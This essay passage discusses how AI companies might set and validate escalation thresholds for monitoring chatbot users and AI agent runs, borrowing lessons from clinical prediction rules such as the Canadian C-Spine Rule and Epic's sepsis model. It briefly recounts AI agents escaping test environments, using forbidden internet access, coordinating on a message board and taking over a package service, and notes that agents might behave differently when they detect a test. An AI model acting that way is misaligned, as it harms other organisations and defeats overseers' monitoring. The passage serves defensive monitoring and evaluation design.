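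Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to a police visit. Someone with violent thoughts who says nothing won't see the crisis resources the chatbot would have offered, and the monitor will have nothing to flag. A lower threshold could therefore reduce the rule's sensitivity instead of raising it. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but a company should not assume it is zero.

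The last problem with lowering the threshold is that it can overload reviewers. Ten reviewers, each reading for 30 hours a week, would need between five and six weeks to review the 10,089 flagged accounts at ten minutes each. Doubling the number of flags would push that past eleven weeks, and the most urgent cases could wait in the queue while their windows closed. So lowering the threshold can reduce e for every case, even before tired reviewers start dismissing real alarms.

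Most of these objections concern the police, and a company can do a good deal before calling them. OpenAI has added several such steps. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Technopolis News reports that users who try to get sexual material involving children face a warning and a 24-hour suspension, and that repeat offenders risk permanent removal.

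Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme, an adult user can choose someone for the company to alert in a serious safety situation. A trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. OpenAI admits that an alert may not always reflect what the user is experiencing, but a mistaken message to someone the user chose is probably much less harmful than a mistaken visit from the police.

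A company can also undo some of these steps. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, which reduces the harm of banning the wrong person, but an appeal after an arrest comes too late to prevent most of the damage.

This reply is persuasive for reviews and short pauses, with two reservations. A company will use mild responses far more often, so the total harm they do can still be large. For example, pausing all 10,089 flagged accounts would interrupt 9,999 harmless people. Mild responses can also warn a dangerous user, who may then move to another service or hide their intentions better. This would lower e for every later step, so a company that thinks a referral is likely should consider making it before sending a warning.

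### Who should decide how bad each mistake is?

Probabilities alone can't determine the threshold. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* says that doctors must weigh the chance of disease against costs and benefits that are often difficult to quantify. Medicine leaves much of that weighing to the patient. In the biopsy example, a parent of young children may want a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while someone who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to their formula for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold.

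This works because one person bears the consequences of both mistakes. With a police referral, a false alarm harms the user, while a missed threat could kill someone else, so neither person has a good claim to decide for both.

The company's own interests may push its thresholds in different directions. When an internal test looks suspicious, the company pays for the pause, but other organisations may suffer the harm, as Hugging Face did, so it will be tempted to set the threshold too high. With police referrals, it may be tempted to set the threshold too low, at least after a widely reported attack. A wrongful referral does the company little harm and rarely becomes public, while failing to refer someone who later kills can bring its executives before government ministers.

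The mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts whom O'Leary mentions can help estimate the formula's p, how likely an attack is, and e, how much a police visit would help. They have no special authority on how many innocent people the police should question to prevent one death. That is a political question, so a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should set at least the limits for police referrals after hearing from civil liberties groups and victims' families. A company can reasonably set its own figures for internal reviews, where it bears most of the burden.

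Whoever sets the threshold must be free to consider both unnecessary escalations and missed incidents. When the Commission on Human Medicines changed the paracetamol rule, cost-effectiveness was outside its remit, and the health departments adopted the change without a formal cost-benefit analysis.

The parties may not need to agree on an exact threshold. In the million-account example, suppose a victims' group would accept 99 wrongful referrals to find one dangerous user, which is a threshold of 1%, while a civil liberties group would accept only nine, a threshold of 10%. Both groups should prefer using the monitor and reviewer together to using the monitor alone or making no referrals. If the civil liberties group would accept only four wrongful referrals, a threshold of 20%, the two groups would disagree about whether to use the combined rule, and the company would need a more accurate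 rule to satisfy both.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies don't reveal the threshold its staff apply. A company has good reason to keep some details of its monitoring secret, but it could publish how many wrongful referrals it will accept for each real threat without helping anyone evade its monitors.

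## How can a rule be tested when outcomes are rare and late?

A company that publishes how many wrongful referrals it will accept still has to find out whether its rule stays within that limit. Cowley and colleagues set out how far doctors can rely on a medical rule after each stage of testing. Doctors can use a rule cautiously once it has worked in patients like those it was developed on, though only for similar patients, and can trust its predictions more widely once it has worked in varied hospitals. They should let it direct patients' care only after an impact study has shown that it improves doctors' decisions.

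For a chatbot company, next quarter's flagged accounts would correspond to similar patients, and users writing in another language would be a new setting. A new model is probably a new setting too, so product updates alone can put a rule in a new setting several times a year.

### Testing two rules on the same patients

*The Canadian C-Spine Rule versus the NEXUS Low-Risk Criteria* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2003) compared two rules for deciding which patients need a neck X-ray. NEXUS, an American set of five criteria, had already been tested in a validation study of 34,069 patients. Doctors at nine Canadian hospitals assessed 8,283 patients with both rules before any X-ray, and 169 of them had an important injury.

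| | C-Spine Rule | NEXUS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Important injuries identified | 161 of 162 | 147 of 162 |
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 45.1% | 36.8% |
| Patients the rule would X-ray | 55.9% | 66.6% |
| Agreement between two doctors (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.47 |

These figures leave out 845 patients whom doctors did not ask to turn their heads, a step the C-Spine Rule requires. Seven of them had important injuries. If the rule had cleared all seven, its sensitivity would have been 95.3%, and its lead over NEXUS could plausibly have been due to chance. An escalation rule for AI incidents will have the same problem if it depends on a finding that responders often fail to collect. A team should report those cases separately and calculate the results twice, first counting all of them as escalated and then counting none.

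The comparison also covers only about two-thirds of eligible patients. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, doctors did not enrol 3,603 of the 12,521 eligible patients, and another 635 had no outcome assessment. Ebell, who summarised the study for family doctors, still concluded that emergency staff could use the C-Spine Rule safely with proper training.

The C-Spine Rule had an advantage over NEXUS because the team that wrote it was testing it in the same country and the same kind of hospital, while NEXUS was being tested in a less familiar setting. *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures* (Feller, Wingbermühle and colleagues, 2025) later combined ten studies of the C-Spine Rule, covering 35,544 patients. Sensitivity was still 99.9%, but specificity was only 18.8%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 44%. If 2% of patients have an injury, that specificity would mean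 sending about 82% of patients for an X-ray instead of 56%. Feller and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, so the true specificity could be much higher. Still, a company that borrows another company's escalation rule should expect the number of false alarms to change, even if the rule still catches the dangerous cases.

### How much weak testing exaggerates accuracy

*Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) examined 287 validation studies to see whether those with weaker designs reported higher accuracy. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a rule flags a harmful case divided by the odds that it flags a harmless one.

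| Weakness in the study | Apparent odds ratio multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers applied the rule after the outcome was known | 2.2 | 1.2–4.3 |
| Some cases had a different check on the outcome | 2.0 | 1.2–3.1 |
| Fewer than 100 harmed or 100 unharmed patients | 1.9 | 1.2–3.1 |

An AI company's first validation study could easily have all three weaknesses. It would probably start from known incidents, learn about referred users from the police and about everyone else from the news, and have far fewer than 100 harmful cases. If the three effects multiplied, a rule that appeared to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might really have about 76% of each. This estimate is rough because the confidence intervals are wide and the studies may have differed in other ways. But the direction of the error is clear enough that a company should treat a good result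 from such a study as a best case.

Medical researchers often fall short of their own standards. Ban and colleagues checked studies against seven design standards and found that only a quarter met four or more. In 72% of all the studies, it was unclear whether the people judging the outcome knew what the rule had predicted.

### Two accurate rules with different results

After the head-to-head test, Stiell, Clement and colleagues ran an impact study at 12 emergency departments with 11,824 patients (*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*). They randomly chose six departments to adopt the rule. Doctors there had an hour's teaching, and to order an X-ray they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The share of patients who had neck imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% at these departments. It rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the other six, so without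 a comparison group the researchers would have underestimated the effect. The difference lasted through a further year without the reminders.

The same research group ran a similar trial of the CT Head Rule, which had been derived just as carefully. The rule identified all 88 important brain injuries among the patients whose forms doctors had completed. But *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* reports that scanning rose from 63% to 76% of patients at the hospitals that adopted the rule and from 68% to 74% at the others. A second randomised trial, which added feedback to doctors on their own scanning, also found no real fall in scanning.

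Morgenstern (2023) argues in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule* that results like these should count for more than the rule's accuracy. That is right for judging whether hospitals benefit from promoting the rule. But the results are weaker evidence that the rule does harm, because scanning increased in both groups and the difference between them could be due to chance.

An AI company could run a trial like the C-Spine trial by randomly choosing which on-call teams use a new escalation rule. The C-Spine trial's main outcome was the use of imaging. An AI trial could measure how long responders take to contain a suspicious run and how many harmless runs they stop, without waiting for disasters. The teams would have to work on separate systems, because otherwise one team's pause might also protect the other team's servers.

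Few AI products in medicine have had this kind of test. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

### What a clean record proves

The C-Spine Rule caught all 23 important injuries in the impact study, and no patient came to harm. That sounds conclusive, but 23 is a small number. Suppose a rule really misses a share m of harmful cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the largest miss rate that is still plausible, we set that chance at 5% and solve for m:

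(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Harmful cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Medical papers usually report a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. For the 23 neck injuries, its upper limit is a miss rate of 15%.

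A rule that caught all ten of the incidents in the exercise by Gomez and colleagues could still miss a quarter of similar cases in future. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 harmful cases if the rule missed none, and about 470 if it missed one. A company that confirms ten such cases a year would need 30 years to reach 300. The C-Spine team eventually reached this scale. Stiell and colleagues count 380 injured patients across the derivation, validation and impact studies, and report a sensitivity of 99.7%, with a lower limit of 98%. The first of those studies began in 1996, and the anatomy of the neck stayed the same throughout.

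Most AI companies will therefore never show that a rule catches nearly every case of one kind of serious harm, but they can realistically hope to find out whether it is bad. A rule that misses half of all harmful cases has only about a 3% chance of catching five in a row, so even a handful of cases can expose a poor rule.

### Waiting for the outcome

Every case needs the same follow-up period, or recent decisions will look better than old ones. Suppose a company closes a batch of signals on the first day of each month from January to June, and six signals in each batch lead to harm over the next six months, one per month. By the end of June, the company will know about all six harms from January's batch but only one from June's. It will have seen 21 of the 36 harms. If it counts the other 15 signals as harmless, it will wrongly conclude that its decisions improved every month.

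The simplest solution is to judge only January's batch, since it is the only one with six months of follow-up. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients join a study at different times, can also use the other five. It estimates the risk in the first month after closing from all six batches and the risk in the sixth month from January's alone, then combines the monthly figures. This assumes that June's signals will develop as January's did, which may be wrong if the company released a new model in April. It also assumes that people who can no longer be tracked are no more dangerous than the rest, which is doubtful for banned users.

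Long delays in outcomes can stop a monitoring system from working. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model that became less accurate over time, with an alarm set to go off when precision (positive predictive value) fell by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring the model's inputs instead didn't help, because those alerts appeared even before anything had gone wrong and were unrelated to the size of the problem.

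Some systems estimate their own accuracy from the model's confidence in each prediction while they wait for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates are usually too high when the relationship between the findings and the outcome changes. For example, if dangerous users learned to avoid a monitor's trigger phrases, the monitor would rate their accounts as harmless with high confidence, and the company's estimate of the monitor's accuracy would stay high.

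Many medical AI companies don't seem to have planned for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Looking for harm only where the rule found it

Verification bias arises when researchers check outcomes mainly for the cases that a rule flagged. Missed cases then go undetected, so the rule's sensitivity looks higher than it is. Ban and colleagues distinguish partial verification, in which researchers leave some cases unchecked, from differential verification, in which they check some cases with a different and often weaker method.

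The C-Spine impact study had to use a weaker check for patients who went home without an X-ray. The researchers looked for return visits over the next 30 days and searched the records of the specialist centres that would normally treat a serious neck injury. They admit that a few patients could have gone to a hospital outside the study, though they think it unlikely. The method is reasonable for a broken neck because people who have one tend to go back to a doctor.

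It would work much less well for a closed signal about a violent user, because the victim may not know that a chatbot was involved. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had instead committed a less publicised assault, OpenAI might still have the case on record as resolved by a ban.

### When escalation prevents the harm

An escalation that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. Suppose a rule escalates 100 users, 20 of whom would otherwise have attacked someone, and misses five other attackers. Police visits stop 16 of the 20. The company's records will show four attacks by users it escalated and five by users it didn't.

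| | If nobody had acted | In the company's records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive predictive value | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 25 (80%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

If the company used these records to revise its rule, it would learn to ignore the signs that had led it to the most dangerous people. It could correct the figures if it knew how often a visit prevents an attack, but nobody appears to have measured this. Four attacks after visits would mean there were 20 would-be attackers if visits stop 80% of them, but only eight if visits stop half.

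Hospitals have the same problem when doctors treat a patient because a model predicted high risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that researchers can sometimes still detect a failing model by comparing patients with similar findings. One way to make the comparison valid is to ensure that, among such patients, the decision to treat has no hidden link with how ill they are. That would be difficult in a police referral, where a reviewer may act on a sense of menace that the recorded findings don't capture.

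A more direct method is to leave some cases alone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, in which researchers keep part of the population outside the model's influence and see what happens to them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that ethical, legal and practical limits can rule this out, and they clearly would for credible threats of violence. A company could still use the idea for minor signals, for example by randomly giving some a second review after one day and others after a week, if it considered both delays acceptable. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests repeating such tests periodically, because the effect of predictions on outcomes may change.

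If responders pause a suspicious AI agent run, engineers could copy its saved state into a sealed environment with imitation targets and let it continue, an option no hospital has. If the agent attacked those targets in six of 20 repeats, that would suggest that the pause had been worthwhile, even though nothing had happened in the real world. This is only a proposal, and it would be hard to do well because the engineers would have to copy everything that influenced the agent, including other agents and any message board, and the agent might behave differently if it detected the imitation.

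### Tests an AI team can run now

A team can run four kinds of test without waiting years for outcomes, although none of them shows that a rule prevents harm.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old logs | Whether the rule would have fired, and when | What people would have done about it |
| Running the rule silently | Workload and timing on new signals | Whether responders would follow it |
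| Planting test cases | Whether monitors and staff catch known patterns | How closely real cases follow those patterns |
| Auditing closed signals | How many harmful cases the rule missed | Harm that leaves no trace auditors can find |

The quickest test is replay, which means applying the rule to past cases. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* describes a medical example, in which researchers applied the NEXUS criteria to the existing records of 8,924 patients and found that the criteria missed 10 of 148 important injuries. That sensitivity of 93% is close to the 90.7% in the head-to-head test, so replay predicted NEXUS's performance fairly well. But the same records could not fairly test the C-Spine Rule, because Stiell's team had derived that rule from them. Similarly, a company that wrote its rule after the Hugging Face attack can't use the attack to show that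 the rule works.

The company also needs logs that show what was visible at each moment. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that stores each model's inputs, outputs, version and times, along with clinicians' responses. But a replay has to leave out those responses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that a model can predict recorded events well yet be of no use before clinicians have recognised the problem. An AI rule could have the same flaw if it treated "a senior engineer opened this log" as a warning sign. It would do well on old cases, but only by detecting that someone was already worried.

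In a silent trial, the rule runs on new signals while responders work as usual without seeing its results. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital in which researchers predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, hid the predictions from doctors, and compared them with the actual stays. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same approach for features built on language models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is no agreed way to run silent trials yet.

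An AI company could use a silent trial to measure how many signals the rule escalates each night and whether it fires before responders would have noticed the problem themselves. The trial removes hindsight, because nobody knows the outcomes when the rule is applied. But *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that silent use can't directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. The CT Head Rule shows why this matters, since it would probably have done very well in a silent trial.

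There is also an ethical problem if the silent rule flags what looks like an imminent attack that the responders have missed. The company should appoint someone outside the trial to read the most serious flags and act on them. This would make the results slightly harder to interpret, but withholding a warning for the sake of cleaner data would be indefensible.

Planted cases are the easiest way to get a large sample. A team could write 300 invented conversations, or run 300 agents told to misbehave, and count how many cases reach the right person within the time limit. If all 300 did, the miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be below 1%. The result would be weak evidence about real dangerous users, who may be less obvious than the ones a safety team invents. Staff may also recognise the tests and respond faster than usual. Someone also has to make sure no planted threat reaches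 the police.

### Auditing closed signals

An audit is the most useful of these tests for estimating how many harmful cases a rule misses, because it checks closed signals that the company would not otherwise review. Suppose a rule escalates 500 of the 10,000 signals it handles in a year, and investigators find that 45 of those 500 were harmful. Complaints and news reports reveal that five of the 9,500 closed signals also led to harm. Without an audit, the company would estimate that the rule catches 45 of 50 harmful cases, a sensitivity of 90%.

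It chooses 950 of the 9,500 closed signals at random, waits until the follow-up period ends, and investigates them as thoroughly as it did the escalated ones. It finds three harmful cases. Each audited signal represents ten closed ones, so the best estimate is that 30 of the closed signals were harmful, and estimated sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% (45 out of 75).

With only three cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 34% to 88%. If the audit had found none, the miss rate among the closed signals could still have been as high as about 0.3% by the 3/n rule. That is 30 missed cases, so the audit could not have ruled out a sensitivity of 60%.

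The company can get more from the same effort by auditing a larger share of the signals just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. It would then have to weight the results. If auditors read half of the borderline signals and one in 20 of the others, each harmful case they find counts as two in the borderline group and 20 in the rest. They should still sample the apparently safe signals, because a single miss there could mean the rule has a serious blind spot.

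Audits also reduce users' privacy. In this example, investigators would look into 950 people or agent runs that the company had already decided to leave alone, and 947 of them would be harmless. For conversations, a company could reduce the intrusion by removing names before the first reading and identifying the user only if the auditor found the case worrying. But the auditor couldn't tell from that reading what the user later did, and so would miss some harmful cases.

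A language model could read all 9,500 closed signals instead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a similar system in medicine, which uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. It warns that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong. If the auditing model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless signals, it would produce about 95 false alarms, roughly three times the number of real cases. People could check the flagged signals in a few days. The harmful signals the model overlooked would be a bigger problem, especially if it had the same weaknesses as the original monitor, so people should still read a random sample of the signals it cleared.

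## Why have clinical rules failed in use?

Hospitals often start using a prediction tool before testing it on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Some of these tools have done much worse than their developers' figures suggested. Five cases are especially useful for writing escalation rules: two tools for spotting sepsis, and one each for predicting stroke, dangerous causes of fainting, and suicide.

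### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The model is probably medicine's closest equivalent to an AI company's monitor, because it runs automatically on everyone and most of the people it scores are in no danger.

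University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

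Doctors who checked each patient only at the first alert would have to see eight patients to find one case of sepsis. If they checked again every time the score crossed the threshold, they would need 109 checks to find one case that developed within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the start of sepsis to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team left out scores that crossed the threshold only after a doctor had acted.

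A later study of 77,000 patients measured how much this timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's AUC was 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model's scores seemed to reflect doctors' existing suspicions, which showed in the tests and treatments they ordered.

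Epic disputed the first study. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says that the researchers chose a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a weak defence, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases the model already missed. Epic argues more convincingly that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, although it would take nearly 40 alerts for each of those patients.

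The strongest evidence in the model's favour comes from a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose carers saw the alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for other patients. The patients whose carers saw the alerts also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argues that researchers should ask whether doctors do better with the model, not just how well the model does alone.

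Tarabichi is right, and the trial shows that a fairly inaccurate alert can still help. But the trial had only 598 patients, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that the alert came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The pharmacists may have produced much of the benefit. An AI company could learn from this that who receives an alert matters, as well as how accurate the alert is.

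### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 82% and 92%, and it beat the old model at every site. The AUC was still 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the problem of late signs.

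False alarms remain common. When each site set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more alerts.

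Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The study also counted patients as septic only if they eventually received antibiotics and a test for infection, so it could not count untreated sepsis, a form of verification bias.

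*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with how models that predict sepsis are usually evaluated. Researchers typically take the model's highest score in the hours just before sepsis began for patients who had it, but the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Doctors can't make that comparison at the time because they don't know when sepsis will begin.

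Tuttle and colleagues tested the new sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Its AUC was 86% by the usual method. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 62%, and the model gave 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 53%, probably because patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, which muted the later true one.

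The 62% figure may be unusually low. It comes from hospitals that hadn't tuned the model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got 75% to 85% from a similar analysis at sites that had. The danger of muting alerts probably applies more widely. If OpenAI's responders had muted alerts about the package service for ten days after deciding on 27 June 2026 to let the test run continue, they would have silenced the outage alert on 5 July. Muting only exact repeats would be safer, because an alert of a new kind or a higher severity would still get through.

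By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### A stroke score that Britain dropped

A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but the patient may have a full stroke within days. Doctors developed the ABCD2 score to decide who needed to see a specialist urgently. It gives up to seven points based on age, high blood pressure, diabetes, and the type and duration of symptoms. Older guidelines allowed patients with low scores to wait up to a week.

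*Evidence review for transient ischaemic attack (TIA) prediction rules* (2019), by NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, found AUCs between 56% and 76% for predicting strokes in the first week. The table shows the results from one pooled analysis of 16 groups of patients.

| ABCD2 score | Patients | Strokes within 7 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–3 (low) | 680 | 7 (1.0%) |
| 4–5 (medium) | 902 | 32 (3.5%) |
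| 6–7 (high) | 253 | 9 (3.6%) |

Low scorers had a lower risk, but they still had 7 of the 48 strokes. The score also failed to separate the high group from the medium one.

The score gives no points for some of the main causes of stroke, including a badly narrowed artery in the neck and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. *Clinical Risk Score for Predicting Recurrence Following a Cerebral Ischemic Event* cites a study in which one in five low scorers had a narrowed artery that was causing symptoms. *The ABCD and ABCD2 Scores and the Risk of Stroke* describes another study, in which 5.8% of patients with low scores on an earlier version had a stroke within a week, and disease of the large arteries was the only independent predictor.

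Doctors were also using the score on the wrong patients. It is meant for patients who have had a TIA, but 40% to 50% of referred patients have something else, such as a migraine, according to *Reducing time-to-unit among patients referred to an outpatient stroke assessment unit*. Wardlaw, Brazzelli and colleagues (2015) calculated in *ABCD2 score and secondary stroke prevention* that 52% of the patients at a typical clinic would score four or more, so the score did little to reduce the urgent workload. Some doctors also miscalculated the score. In one study that NICE reviewed, the score's AUC was 56% when the treating doctors calculated the score and 65% when the study's coordinating centre did.

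Some evidence still supports using the score. In *Stroke risk after transient ischemic attack in a Norwegian prospective cohort*, only 1 of 206 low scorers had a stroke within a week. *ABCD3-I and ABCD2 Scores in a TIA Population with Low Stroke Risk* suggests that places without a rapid clinic could use the score to help identify patients who can safely wait. But few of the Norwegian patients with high scores had strokes either. Nearly all the patients had received fast treatment, which may have prevented the strokes that would have shown whether the score worked.

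In *Stroke and transient ischaemic attack in over 16s* (2019), NICE advised doctors not to use scores to decide how urgently to refer a patient, and recommended that specialists see everyone with a suspected TIA within 24 hours. This was still its advice in 2026. NICE could recommend seeing everyone this quickly because daily TIA clinics had become much more common and seeing low-risk patients quickly did them no harm. It acknowledged that some hospitals would need substantial extra money to run a clinic seven days a week.

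An AI company could do the same wherever the number of signals is manageable. If agents break out of their test environments 30 times a week, a team can probably investigate every case within a day and doesn't need a score to rank them. It couldn't investigate 10,000 flagged accounts that way. Any score the company uses should include the likely routes to harm. A score based only on an agent's behavior could rate the agent as low risk even though the agent holds a password to another company's servers.

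A quick first check doesn't remove the need for a later one. *Long-term risk of stroke after transient ischaemic attack* found that no low-scoring patients at a Bulgarian hospital had a stroke in the first week, but 7.5% had one within three years.

### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Most people with syncope (fainting) are fine, but a few have a dangerous heart rhythm or internal bleeding. The San Francisco Syncope Rule of 2004 classes a patient as at risk if they have any of five findings: an abnormal heart tracing (ECG), a history of heart failure, shortness of breath, a low red-cell count or low blood pressure. In the study that Quinn and colleagues used to develop the rule, it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 62% for serious events within seven days. When they tested it on new patients in 2006, the figures were 98% and 56%.

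Later results varied widely. Saccilotto and colleagues pooled 12 studies in 2011 and estimated the rule's sensitivity at 87%. This means it missed about one serious case in eight, compared with the one in 50 its developers had found in 2006.

Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues think the ECG finding was too broad. The rule counts any rhythm other than the normal one and any change since the patient's last ECG, or any abnormality if there is no earlier ECG. Doctors can easily disagree about such a finding, and hospitals with poor records will apply it differently from hospitals with good ones. The derivation study, like the other early fainting studies, also included patients whose serious condition was already obvious.

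Overfitting is probably not the main cause, because the rule's sensitivity held up when its developers tested it on new patients. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed to the later drop.

The rule's supporters can fairly say that many later studies used it on the wrong patients. Saccilotto and colleagues found that when doctors applied it only to people whose fainting was still unexplained after a first examination, no more than about 2% of those it cleared had a serious outcome. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what else the doctor can do for a patient who goes home. Thiruganasambandamoorthy's team judged that none of the nine existing tools was good enough for general use and set out to derive a new one from 5,000 patients.

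"Unusual network activity" could easily be as hard to apply consistently in an AI escalation rule as "abnormal ECG" is in a clinical one. Almost any agent run could meet it, and a newly launched system has no earlier logs to compare against. A team would do better to write a criterion that two people can check in the same way, such as "the agent contacted more than 20 machines outside its list".

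### Predicting death is different from finding disease early

The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA) gives a patient one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and needs no laboratory test. An international group introduced it in 2016 after finding that patients with a suspected infection were much more likely to die or need a long stay in intensive care if they had two or more points.

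Many hospitals then used qSOFA to screen for sepsis, which is a different task. Patients who are confused and have low blood pressure are often already very ill, so a tool that relies on these signs will find many cases late. qSOFA isn't especially sensitive even for predicting death. Fernando and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2018 and found that it identified about 61% of the patients with infections who went on to die, while the older SIRS criteria identified 88%. But SIRS also flagged about three-quarters of the survivors, compared with only 28% for qSOFA.

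qSOFA's developers presented it as a prompt to look more closely at a patient, and said that a low score should not stop doctors from investigating. It still works reasonably well as a prompt and takes about a minute. But in 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international guidelines, recommended against using qSOFA instead of SIRS or similar scores as the only screening tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that Epic's second model also outperforms qSOFA.

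An AI team could repeat this mistake by studying only how severe incidents became. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' takeover of the package service would probably predict serious harm well, but staff found it only six days before the intrusion. They had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access about 46 days before. A rule that gave most weight to the takeover might look more accurate but leave far less time to act. The team should record how much time each finding left to act as well as how well it predicted harm.

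### Scoring people for suicide or violence

Mental health staff have long used questionnaires and checklists to rate patients' risk of suicide. Carter and colleagues pooled studies of these scales in 2017 and found that about 5.5% of the people rated as high risk later died by suicide. In a 2016 analysis of psychiatric patients, Large and colleagues estimated that such ratings had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, so close to half of the suicides were among patients whom staff had not rated as high risk.

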